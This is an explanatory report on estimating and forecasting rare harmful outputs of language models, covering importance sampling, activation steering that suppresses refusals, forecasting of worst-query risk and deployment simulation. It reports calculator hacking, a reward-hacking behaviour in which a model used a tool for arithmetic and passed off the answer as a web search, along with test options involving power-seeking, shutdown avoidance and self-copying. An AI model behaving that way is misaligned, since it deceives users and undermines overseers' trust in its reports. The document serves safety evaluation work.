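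Language models are easier to test than cars or aircraft in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies cheaply. ChatGPT processed 300 million messages in about three hours in mid-2025. Replaying past conversations can supply realistic queries, though it can still miss very rare failures. But someone or something also has to judge the responses, and Butler and Finelli observed that deciding whether each of a program's answers is correct often takes much longer than running the program.

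### When most alarms are false

Developers can't have people read 300 million responses, so they use an automated grader, which makes mistakes. Suppose one response in a million is a real failure, and the grader catches every failure but also flags one harmless response in 1,000. In a million responses, it will flag the one real failure and about 1,000 harmless responses, so only about one flag in 1,000 marks a real failure.

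This grader is right 99.9% of the time, which would be excellent for measuring a failure that occurs in 5% of responses. But it can't show that a test is clean of a one-in-a-million failure, because even a perfect model would get about 1,000 flags in a million responses. Subtracting the expected false alarms doesn't help, because their number typically varies by about 30 from one test to the next by chance, so nobody would notice one extra flag.

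People can check 1,000 flags in about 33 hours at two minutes each, which is practical. But a test meant to establish a bound of 1 in 100 million needs 300 million responses, on which this grader would raise 300,000 false alarms. Checking those would take 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for five people.

A second grader could check the flags first. If it also made one false alarm in 1,000, and its mistakes were independent of the first grader's, only about one false alarm per million responses would remain. But the responses that the first grader wrongly flagged are probably confusing, such as a chemistry lesson that resembles a recipe for poison, so the second grader is likely to misjudge many of them too.

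Making the grader less sensitive reduces false alarms but usually makes it miss more real failures. If it misses half of them, a test with no flags can only bound the failure rate at $6/n$. If it can't detect a type of failure at all, such as a subtle error in a drug dose, the test will look clean however often the model makes that mistake.

### Searching for failures on purpose

Testers can also look for failures by writing the queries most likely to cause them. This is much more efficient than random sampling if the failure depends on an unusual input. Someone who suspects that a chatbot confuses two drugs with similar names can ask about both and find the error in minutes, even if users ask about them only once in 100 million queries.

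One confirmed failure rules out $p = 0$ for the system the testers used, and no number of clean tests can change that. The developer can then study the failure and try to fix it. But the search doesn't establish a failure rate. If the testers find one failure in 5,000 attempts, that figure depends on their skill and persistence as much as on the model.

A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. The rule of three doesn't apply, because the testers didn't draw their queries from normal use. If skilled people have searched for months without finding a failure, the model is probably harder to break than one that failed on the first day, but the search doesn't give a failure rate that can be multiplied by a billion queries.

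Extreme tests can be more informative in other kinds of engineering. If a bridge holds twice its expected load, engineers can reasonably conclude that it will hold the normal load, because strain rises smoothly with weight. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software has no comparable scale of stress. Particular combinations of events trigger its failures, so a program can pass a very demanding test and fail on an ordinary input. They consider "stress testing" of software mainly an aid to debugging and a poor way to measure reliability.

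### Evidence other than sampling

Direct testing can't show that a risk is very low, so a stronger bound needs other support. Some statistical methods need fewer samples because they get more information from each response than a simple count does. Evidence from outside the tests can also help.

The developer's record is one source of evidence besides the test itself. Suppose a company has released ten models and none had a certain serious failure. With a uniform prior on the success rate of the company's methods, the chance that the next model also avoids the failure is $(10+1)/(10+2)$, or 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that it doesn't. This calculation assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software products. They found that adding such a record to a long clean test improves confidence,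 but not dramatically.

A mathematical proof can rule out much more than a clean test, because engineers can sometimes prove that a program will never take a certain action, whatever its inputs. But proofs can contain mistakes, and they apply to a formal description that may not match the real system. They also require a precise definition of failure, which is available for "pays more than $500" but not for "gives dangerous medical advice". Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only if engineers design the system to allow it. For an AI agent, this favours putting the spending limit in a small, separate program that engineers can verify, and leaving the model outside the proof.

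Another approach is to avoid relying on any one component for such a low risk. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry, as Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993, never allowed a safety case to assume that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants had to use separate safety mechanisms to reduce the risk further. Similarly, a company might let an agent pay invoices only if a second program approves the recipient. If each fails once in 10,000 times, independently of the other, a wrong payment goes through once in 100 million times. Confirming the two individual rates takes about 30,000 clean tests each, compared with 300 million to test the combination directly.

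The saving depends on the programs failing independently, and Butler and Finelli show how easily testers could be wrong about that. In their example, three programs vote on each answer. Each fails on average once in 100,000 hours, and the chance of two failing together is one in 10 million per hour. Engineers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If they concluded that the programs fail independently, they would think the system about 300 times more reliable than it is.

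The payment system has the same weakness if one forged supplier record can fool both the agent and the program that checks it. In the worst case, the checker stops none of the agent's mistakes, and a wrong payment goes through once in 10,000 times. Unless the company has some other reason to believe that the two fail independently, it again needs 300 million clean tests of the whole system.

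## Estimating and forecasting rare outputs before release

A model that refuses a request once may give a harmful answer on the thousandth try. Even a query that has produced no harmful answers in testing has an elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled response will be harmful. By measuring this probability for a few hundred queries, testers can forecast how high it will be for the riskiest of many thousands.

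The jump that Angell and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B when they took 10,000 responses per request also appeared in the other three models:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one response at temperature zero | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 responses at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
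| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More sampling can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more once the researchers had taken about 1,000 responses per request.

Sampling a query many times and counting the failures gives an estimate of its elicitation probability, but rare failures require far more samples. It takes about ten failures to measure the probability to within roughly a third. A query that fails once in a million times therefore needs about 10 million responses, and a test set has hundreds of queries.

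### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events, lets testers estimate the rate of rare harmful answers from fewer samples. Testers make an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers often, sample from it, and then correct for how much more likely the alteration made each response.

For one fixed query, let $P(x)$ be the probability that the original model gives the response $x$, and let $Q(x)$ be the probability that the altered model gives it. The testers draw $k$ responses from the altered model. A grader labels each one, with $h(x)=1$ for a harmful response and $h(x)=0$ for any other. The testers then run each response through both models to get $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$, and they compute

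$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

The fraction $P/Q$ is the likelihood ratio. If the altered model gives an answer 1,000 times as often as the original does, each appearance of that answer gets a weight of 1/1,000.

Suppose a model almost always refuses a request, but gives harmful answer A three times in 10,000 and harmful answer B once in 10,000, so the true elicitation probability is 0.0004. The altered model gives A 30% of the time and B 20% of the time, so the likelihood ratios are 0.001 for A and 0.0005 for B. Ten responses from the altered model might include three As, two Bs and five refusals. The estimate is then $(3 \times 0.001 + 2 \times 0.0005)/10 = 0.0004$. With four As and one B, it would be 0.00045. Ten responses from the original model would contain no harmful answer 99.6% of the time.

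Angell and colleagues make the altered model with activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes internally as it writes, without retraining. They average these numbers over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction associated with refusal, and partly removing it makes the model refuse less often.

Long responses make the estimate less reliable because a response's likelihood ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If every token of a 200-token response is 5% less likely under the original model, the ratio for the whole response is $0.95^{200}$, or about 0.00004. Small differences between responses then produce enormous differences between their ratios, and a few responses can dominate the estimate.

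The researchers limit this in two ways. They can let the altered model write only the first few tokens and have the original model finish the answer, since every token the original writes has a ratio of 1. If the altered model writes ten tokens, the ratio in the example is about 0.6. They can also blend the two models' token probabilities so that the altered model can produce anything the original can. They compare many settings on a tenth of the requests and keep the one closest to an ideal sampler, which would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original model gives them.

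The method's estimates from 1,000 responses per request mostly agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary responses. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. It could estimate probabilities around one in 10,000 from 500 responses, whereas 500 ordinary responses would contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time.

The method also worked on questions that were not harmful. The researchers used 20 leading questions to test for hallucination (making up facts) and 20 to test for sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). One question was about the mating habits of the Pacific Tree Octopus, an animal that doesn't exist. The method's advantage over ordinary sampling was greater for sycophancy, the rarer failure.

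### When the estimate goes wrong

Importance sampling becomes unreliable when the altered model rarely produces one of the original model's failures. Suppose the model in the example also gives a third harmful answer, C, with probability 0.0006, which raises the true probability of a harmful answer to 0.001. The steering barely affects C, and the altered model gives it with probability 0.001, so its likelihood ratio is 0.6.

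In 99 runs out of 100, the ten responses contain no C, and the estimate is about 0.0004, less than half the true value. In the remaining run, a C appears and adds 0.06, which makes the estimate about 60 times too high. The average over many runs is correct, but a tester who does only one run will probably get a figure that is too low, with no sign of the error.

An estimate of zero means only that the sample contained no harmful answer. Angell and colleagues estimated a zero probability that Qwen2.5-7B would give a harmful answer to a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, but a 14% probability when the request was reworded.

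The smallest estimates are the hardest to check, because even ten harmful answers among 10,000 ordinary responses are consistent with a true rate of roughly 5 to 18 in 10,000. When the researchers compared the two methods, they left out the requests for which ordinary sampling found no harmful answer, although testers most need the other method for those requests. They estimate a rate of five in a trillion for Phi-4 on the request about gender, but nothing confirms that estimate.

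The high estimates have better support. For 100 of the requests, the researchers sampled 100 ordinary responses from Llama-3.1-8B to the original request and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimated risk. At least one response was harmful for 11% of the originals and 61% of the rewordings.

Reweighting doesn't correct the grader's mistakes, because it estimates how often the grader would flag the original model's answers. If the altered model refuses half as often as the original, each refusal has a likelihood ratio of about 2. If the grader wrongly flags one refusal among 1,000 responses, that adds about 0.002 to the estimate. If the true risk is one in a million, the estimate is about 2,000 times too high.

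### Continuing the promising responses

Testers can also use fewer samples without altering the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes all its text from the original model and changes only which unfinished responses the model continues.

Suppose the model has started eight responses to a harmful request, each with a weight of 1/8. After 20 tokens, six look like refusals and two look like partial answers. The method gives each group four places and fills them by drawing from the group at random, so it drops some refusals and copies partial answers. The four refusals split their group's weight of 6/8, so each gets 3/16, and the four partial answers split 2/8, so each gets 1/16. The model then continues all eight. If only one of the partial answers ends up harmful, and none of the refusals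 do, the estimated probability of a harmful response is 1/16.

Repeating this at several checkpoints produces continuations that ordinary sampling would almost never reach, and reduces their weights to compensate. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average no matter how the testers group the responses.

The grouping affects how many samples the method needs. Ideally, each group would contain responses with the same chance of ending badly, but nobody knows that chance in advance. A grader's score on the unfinished text is a poor guide early on, when a response may consist of only a few harmless words. Liu and colleagues therefore group responses by the model's internal activations at first and switch to the grader's score later.

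In a test on TinyStories-33M, a very small model that writes children's stories, the model continued one opening with a toxic story about 1.24 times in 100,000. In runs of 14,336 ordinary samples each, a tester would see no toxic story about 84% of the time. The best version of the new method missed them in about 3% of runs and needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling for the same accuracy. Grouping by the grader's score alone was worse than ordinary sampling, and random grouping was worse still.

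A twofold saving is modest, and single runs remained unreliable. The best version's estimates averaged 1.29 in 100,000 with a standard deviation of 2.00, so one run could easily be off by a factor of several. The paper ranks methods by their distance from a reference value estimated from about a million ordinary samples. Only about 13 of those would have been toxic stories, so the reference value is itself uncertain by more than a quarter. This makes it hard to distinguish the best version's 4% error from the 35% error of Angell and colleagues' method.

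On Llama-3.1-8B, weighted ensembles came within 14% to 26% of the reference for three categories of harmful request, averaged over five runs, compared with 31% to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues. But these failures were not very rare, with probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%. For the category at 2.6%, the budget of 1,024 ordinary samples would contain about 27 harmful answers. In two of the three categories, the altered model in the comparison gave harmful answers less often than the original model. Such a model can't reduce the number of samples needed, so the comparison probably doesn't show the older method at its best.

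Weighted ensembles have a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic and reused their earlier samples. At the lowest threshold, the older method was off by 58%, because the researchers had tuned its altered model to stories that met the original threshold. The versions of the new method that used internal activations were off by about 1% to 2%.

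Steering a model and reading its activations both require access to its internals. Developers have this access for their own models, but outside testers of a commercial chatbot usually don't. Outside testers could still run weighted ensembles if the service let them continue unfinished responses, but they would have to group those responses using only the grader's score.

### Splitting and the problem of random inputs

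A different use of the same idea, called splitting, breaks a rare event into a chain of common ones. If $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$ are rising thresholds on a score $s$ and the rare event is $s \ge L_K$, then, with $L_0 = -\infty$,

$$\Pr(s \ge L_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}).$$

Testers can treat a one-in-a-million event as a chain of six steps, each with a 10% chance. They start with 1,000 random points, keep the 100 with the highest scores, and set the first threshold at the lowest score among those 100. They copy the 100 points until they have 1,000 again, then move each copy at random, rejecting any move that falls below the threshold. After six rounds, they have estimated the one-in-a-million chance from a few thousand points and the moves between rounds.

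*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied splitting to a problem from *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). The problem is to estimate how often a model outputs a particular token when its input consists of randomly drawn tokens and it always picks the most probable next token. The probabilities lie between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The models were small enough for Wu and Hilton to find the approximate answers by brute force, running about 4.3 billion inputs.

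One approach searches for inputs that produce the target token and then applies importance sampling. For the rarest tokens, it often finds no such input and gives an estimate of zero. Another approach splits each set of activations from the model's last layer into the part that favours the target token and everything else, then recombines parts from different inputs. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, but the calculation treats the two parts as independent. In practice, this approach tends to overestimate the probability, especially for the rarest tokens.

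Parulekar and Liu also work with the last layer's activations, which are the points in the splitting procedure. They score each point by the target token's margin over the strongest other token. To move the points, they need a formula for how activations are distributed, and the one they fit is only approximate. Some of the activations they reach may also not correspond to any possible text.

The "proper evaluation" in the title concerns how researchers grade such methods against known probabilities. If the true probability is $q$ and the estimate is $\hat{q}$, Wu and Hilton's main measure of error is

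$$\frac{q}{\hat{q}} - \ln\frac{q}{\hat{q}} - 1.$$

This error is zero for a perfect estimate and infinite for an estimate of zero. To avoid infinite errors, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. The adjusted scores therefore depend on information that a developer with a new model wouldn't have.

Parulekar and Liu replace this measure with

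$$\int_{q}^{\hat{q}} (t-q)(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty for an estimate of zero large but finite, so the adjustment is unnecessary. "Proper" means that a method minimizes its expected error only by reporting its best estimate. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how much more the formula penalizes underestimates than overestimates. At 1.5, the penalties are about equal. At 2, with $\varepsilon$ at zero, the formula reduces to the older measure, in which the penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

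The best method depended on $\alpha$. When underestimates and overestimates counted equally, splitting beat all the older methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. With $\alpha$ at 2, recombination did best because most of its errors were overestimates. A developer who fears missing a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer recombination even though it is less accurate.

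These experiments were much simpler than chatbot use. The largest model had four layers, the inputs were random tokens, and each failure was a single output token. The "true" probabilities are also rough for the rarest tokens, since a one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

### Forecasting the worst query

Even if developers measure the elicitation probability of every test query, users will send queries that weren't in the test, and some of those will be riskier than any test query. Jones and colleagues forecast the worst-query risk, which is the largest elicitation probability among $n$ queries. This risk matters most when people can repeat a query.

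The worst-query risk tends to rise with the number of queries, and Jones and colleagues found that it often rises regularly. They compare their method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down.

They convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises with $p$ and can take any value. A probability of 0.0001 gives a score of −2.22, 0.01 gives −1.53, and 0.5 gives 0.37. The researchers take the ten highest scores in the test and pair each with the fraction $S$ of test queries that score at least as high. With 1,000 test queries, $S$ is 0.001 for the highest score and 0.01 for the tenth. They then fit a straight line to the ten points by least squares:

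$$\ln S = a\psi + b.$$

Among $n$ queries, the highest score should be near the level that a fraction $1/n$ of queries reach. Setting $S = 1/n$ and solving gives $\psi_n = -(\ln n + b)/a$, and the forecast is $p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$. (The paper's final formula has $\ln n - b$ where the line before it implies $\ln n + b$.)

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, $\ln S$ falls in a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues justify choosing the Gumbel distribution by analogy with the regular way language models improve with more training, so whether it holds for a given failure has to be tested.

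Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The riskiest has an elicitation probability of 0.01, the tenth riskiest has 0.0001, and the other eight lie on the line between them. The line then has $a = -3.32$ and $b = -11.98$. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the score by 0.69, which halves $-\ln p$:

| Queries | Score of the worst query | Forecast worst-query risk |
|---|---|---|
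| 1,000 (tested) | −1.53 | 1% |
| 10,000 | −0.83 | 10% |
| 100,000 | −0.14 | 32% |
| 1 million | 0.55 | 56% |

In the test, even the riskiest query failed only once in 100 times, so a test with one response per query would probably have shown no failures. The forecast failure rate for the worst of 100,000 queries from the same source is about one in three.

The forecast depends heavily on the slope. If the riskiest test query had a probability of 0.001 and the tenth-riskiest stayed the same, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 2%.

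### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. The researchers then calculated how likely four models were to respond with one specific sentence containing dangerous information. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, which lack the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The calculation takes little compute because it requires no sampling. But it doesn't count other ways of giving the same information, so most of the probabilities were tiny.

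The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries for sets of 10,000 to 90,000 other queries and compared them with the actual maximums. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the test, which amounts to a log-normal distribution for $-\ln p$, and calculated the expected maximum from that. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten:

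| Test queries | Queries forecast | Straight line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.15 | 2.10 |
| 100 | 90,000 | 1.33 | 2.77 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.29 | 2.03 |
| 1,000 | 90,000 | 1.21 | 2.51 |

Across all the sizes tested, the straight line had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, and the baseline had 2.4, a factor of about 250. The error was lower at 90,000 queries than at 10,000, but this may be partly chance, because 100,000 queries allow only one split of 90,000 for each substance and model.

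Jones and colleagues emphasise that 72% of the straight-line forecasts came within a factor of ten. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. The average absolute errors were below 0.02, so many of the large ratios involve very small probabilities.

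The straight-line method underestimated the worst query in 34% of cases and the baseline in 72%. The researchers expect an unbiased method to do so in 50% of cases. But even if testers knew exactly the level that a fraction $1/n$ of queries reach, the highest of $n$ queries would exceed it with probability $1-(1-1/n)^n$, or about 63% for large $n$. By that standard, the straight-line forecasts are clearly too high on average, which is safer than being too low. The researchers find the same tendency in another experiment and note that it grows as they forecast further ahead.

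The method forecast how many queries would exceed a chosen risk with an average error of about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.7 for the baseline. Using 1,000 test queries, it also forecast the chance of at least one failure over all queries with an error of 1.3, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to what a developer would want to know. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 responses per query and measured the rate at which they contained a key ingredient or step. Forecasts of the worst query's rate were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average (0.17 orders of magnitude). They correctly predicted when that rate would pass 50% three times out of four.

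The researchers also looked for failures that ordinary users might set off. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions companies use to adapt a model to a job, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The average error was 0.05 for the straight-line forecast and 0.12 for the baseline. The errors were 0.14 and 0.18 when no system prompt in the test had made the bad option the more likely choice, which is the case a developer would need to forecast. A model's choice between two written options may differ from what it does when it acts freely.

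### What the forecasts take for granted

Jones and colleagues drew their test queries from the same source as the queries they made forecasts about. If testers write formal questions and users write casual ones, the ten riskiest test queries may be the wrong ones to extrapolate from.

The simulated attackers also didn't adapt to refusals. An attacker who adapts may find a query within 50 attempts that random sampling would produce once in 50,000. Forecasting for a larger number of queries doesn't solve this, because the attacker's queries come from a different distribution from the sampled ones.

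The forecast can also fail if the dangerous queries differ in kind from the risky ones in the test. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains an unusual phrase that makes the model comply every time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing no such query, in which case the ten highest scores will not reflect the risk. Among 90,000 queries, there is an 83% chance that at least one contains the phrase.

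Angell and colleagues made a related forecast without fitting a line. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But each original request had 25 rewordings, which they split at random, so almost every request in the second group also appeared in the first in different words. The formula also can't extrapolate beyond the highest probability in the test. If no test query exceeds $\tau$, then $F(\tau) = 1$ and the predicted chance is zero for any $n$.

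A fitted straight line can be extrapolated beyond the number of queries tested, but the published checks cover at most three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test queries to the 2.5 billion messages that ChatGPT received each day in mid-2025 would mean extrapolating over more than six. Jones and colleagues think their method would extend to such numbers with only slightly more extrapolation. They may be right, but a line that fits well up to 90,000 queries may not fit at larger numbers, and checking this by brute force is impractical because it would take billions of queries.

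The forecasting tests used Claude models from 2024, but many later models write out long reasoning before they answer. For these models, the probability of one fixed sentence directly after the query is not very informative. Importance sampling still works in principle, and Angell and colleagues give the formula, but they tested only single answers from models that don't reason. For a reasoning model, the likelihood ratio would include every token of the reasoning, possibly thousands of them, and a few responses can then determine the whole estimate.

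Importance sampling could still improve the forecasts because it can estimate the chance of any harmful answer, rather than of one fixed sentence. Sampling 1,000 responses for each of 1,000 test queries would require a million responses before the developer could fit the forecast line. Testers can save more responses by dropping queries early when they are clearly not among the ten riskiest. Jones and colleagues also suggest continuing to measure after release, when the developer can refit the line to the queries that users send.

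## Failures first seen among real users, and replaying past conversations to predict them

Sampling one query thousands of times can uncover a rare output, such as a harmful answer that a model gives once in 10,000 tries, but it doesn't help when the failure depends on who is asking. A chatbot might give sensible advice to almost everyone, yet agree nearly every time with a man in a manic episode who wants to give away his savings. Such users are rare, and testers who write ordinary queries won't imitate them. A failure can also depend on a rare situation that anyone might get into, such as a conversation that has continued for months.

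### Small percentages of a billion people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of acute distress in a given week. The last column applies them to a billion weekly users, roughly ChatGPT's audience by September 2026:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week, at 1 billion users |
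|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 700,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.5 million |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published these shares in October 2025. The first row therefore represented about 560,000 people and each of the others about 1.2 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published newer shares, and NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (August 2026) still used the 2025 figure for suicidal users. Some people show more than one sign, so the rows can't be added together.

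Signs this rare are hard to count, because a detector's false alarms can outnumber the real cases. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its measurements improve.

A small random test will probably miss such signs, but testers who know what to look for can write conversations that contain them. OpenAI assembled more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, and its automated graders rated 27% of the earlier GPT-5's replies acceptable, compared with 92% of the updated version's. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, and the clinicians who reviewed replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Still, the public had been using a model that failed most of these conversations. OpenAI's standard tests had long covered suicide and self-harm, but it added tests for other mental health emergencies and emotional reliance only with this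 update.

### Long conversations and old accounts

Rare situations can be harder to recreate than rare users. NPR reported on Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 at age 29. She had confided in ChatGPT for months, in conversations that fill nearly 1,800 pages, and according to her mother, neither her family nor her therapist knew how ill she was. It isn't possible to tell from the transcripts how ChatGPT's replies affected her, but ordinary test conversations are far shorter.

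Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that the Wall Street Journal linked at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting to extended ChatGPT conversations, but notes that such links don't establish causation. OpenAI now tests for unsafe replies in long simulated conversations. In those about self-harm, its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies, compared with 86% for an earlier model. At 99%, a conversation with 100 such replies would contain one failure on average.

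Failures can also depend on an account's history. ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI began rolling out in August 2026, can alert parents when a child discusses suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that the non-profit Common Sense Media tested more than a dozen accounts and got alerts only from those with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. OpenAI replied that linking a parent's account can take hours and that much of the testing may have ended before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. If it is right, the alerts may fail a teenager in a first crisis, whereas OpenAI's explanation would limit the fault to newly linked accounts.

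### Calculator hacking

A failure can also be fairly common and still get through testing if no grader checks for it. GPT-5.1 Thinking, which OpenAI released in November 2025, sometimes used its browser tool to do arithmetic and then behaved as if it had searched the web. Someone who asked whether a train line was running might get an answer that seemed to come from the operator's website, when the tool had only added two numbers.

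OpenAI calls this calculator hacking. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns behaviour that scores well in training without doing what the developers wanted. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists it as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests the model was avoiding having to cite web pages.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the GPT-5 releases it compares. GPT-5.4, another of those releases, presented invented facts as true in 322 of every 100,000 replies, so calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 must have been more common than that. A random sample of 1,000 GPT-5.1 replies would have contained at least three cases of calculator hacking on average.

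So the failure was common enough to appear in an ordinary test. But graders label the failures their instructions describe, and nobody had yet described this one. Users were unlikely to report it either, because they saw only a confident answer, which might have been correct.

The next model, GPT-5.2, engaged in calculator hacking in 11 of every 100,000 replies. Before its full release, OpenAI had tried GPT-5.2 on some real users and read the model's private reasoning with automated monitors. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the model was deceptive in 1.6% of this traffic, significantly less often than GPT-5.1. That figure includes calculator hacking and other behaviour, such as inventing citations. Calculator hacking rose again in GPT-5.4, to about 35 per 100,000 replies, even though OpenAI was tracking it by then.

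### Looking for failures in users' reactions

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for failures that nobody has listed. The method relies on people usually reacting when a chatbot fails them, even if they don't know what went wrong.

A reasoning model, which Sheahan calls an AI judge, reads past conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data. It looks for conversations in which the user's mood worsens and assesses whether ChatGPT may have caused this. If so, it describes the fault and quotes the evidence. AI judges then group similar faults so that staff can see which ones recur.

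One user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote a macro that deleted whole rows, without asking what the user meant or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and lost all their data. A grader that saw only the code might have passed it, since it matched one possible reading of the request. The fault became clear from the user's next message. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row with the same offer to continue. One such offer is harmless, so a test of single replies would not have caught the repetition.

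Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. Flagging these conversations helps find violations, but most of those flagged may still follow the rules. For example, if 2% of other conversations broke the rules, about 4% of the flagged ones would. People also get upset for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

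The method is weakest at finding failures that users like. Someone with a delusion may be delighted when a chatbot confirms it, and many users may enjoy flattery, the fault in a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Sheahan reports that the judges found some faults that users seemed not to notice, but the search still starts from conversations in which the user's mood worsens. The method also finds a failure only after users have encountered it.

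### Deployment simulation, step by step

Developers can look for the same failures earlier by giving a new model the conversations that users had with its predecessor. This is the method that Williams and colleagues tested, and OpenAI calls it deployment simulation. It has six steps:

1. **Sample.** Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after software has removed identifying details. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
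2. **Regenerate.** The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. **Audit.** An automated system searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the researchers' list.
4. **Fix the graders.** The researchers add anything important to the list and write a grader's instructions for each behaviour. After that they don't change the instructions.
5. **Predict.** The share of new replies that a grader flags is the forecast of how often the behaviour will occur after release.
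6. **Check.** After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

To predict how GPT-5.4 would behave, the researchers had it regenerate replies in conversations that people had held with GPT-5.2. They tracked 11 kinds of forbidden content, such as hate, and nine kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies. The study covered roughly 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4.

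The researchers made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcome, but their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. They registered a first set for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release, and replaced it on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. They looked at the real rates a day later.

### How the forecasts compared

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a collection of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The other assumes that each behaviour will be as common in the new model as it was in the previous one.

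The simplest prediction is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one release and the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%). Challenging Prompts got it right in seven (54%), all of which the simulation also got right. If the two methods were equally good, there would be about a 1 in 32 chance of the simulation being right in all five cases where they disagreed, although the cases aren't fully independent, because the same behaviours recur in each release. Over all 27 changes, large and small, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16.

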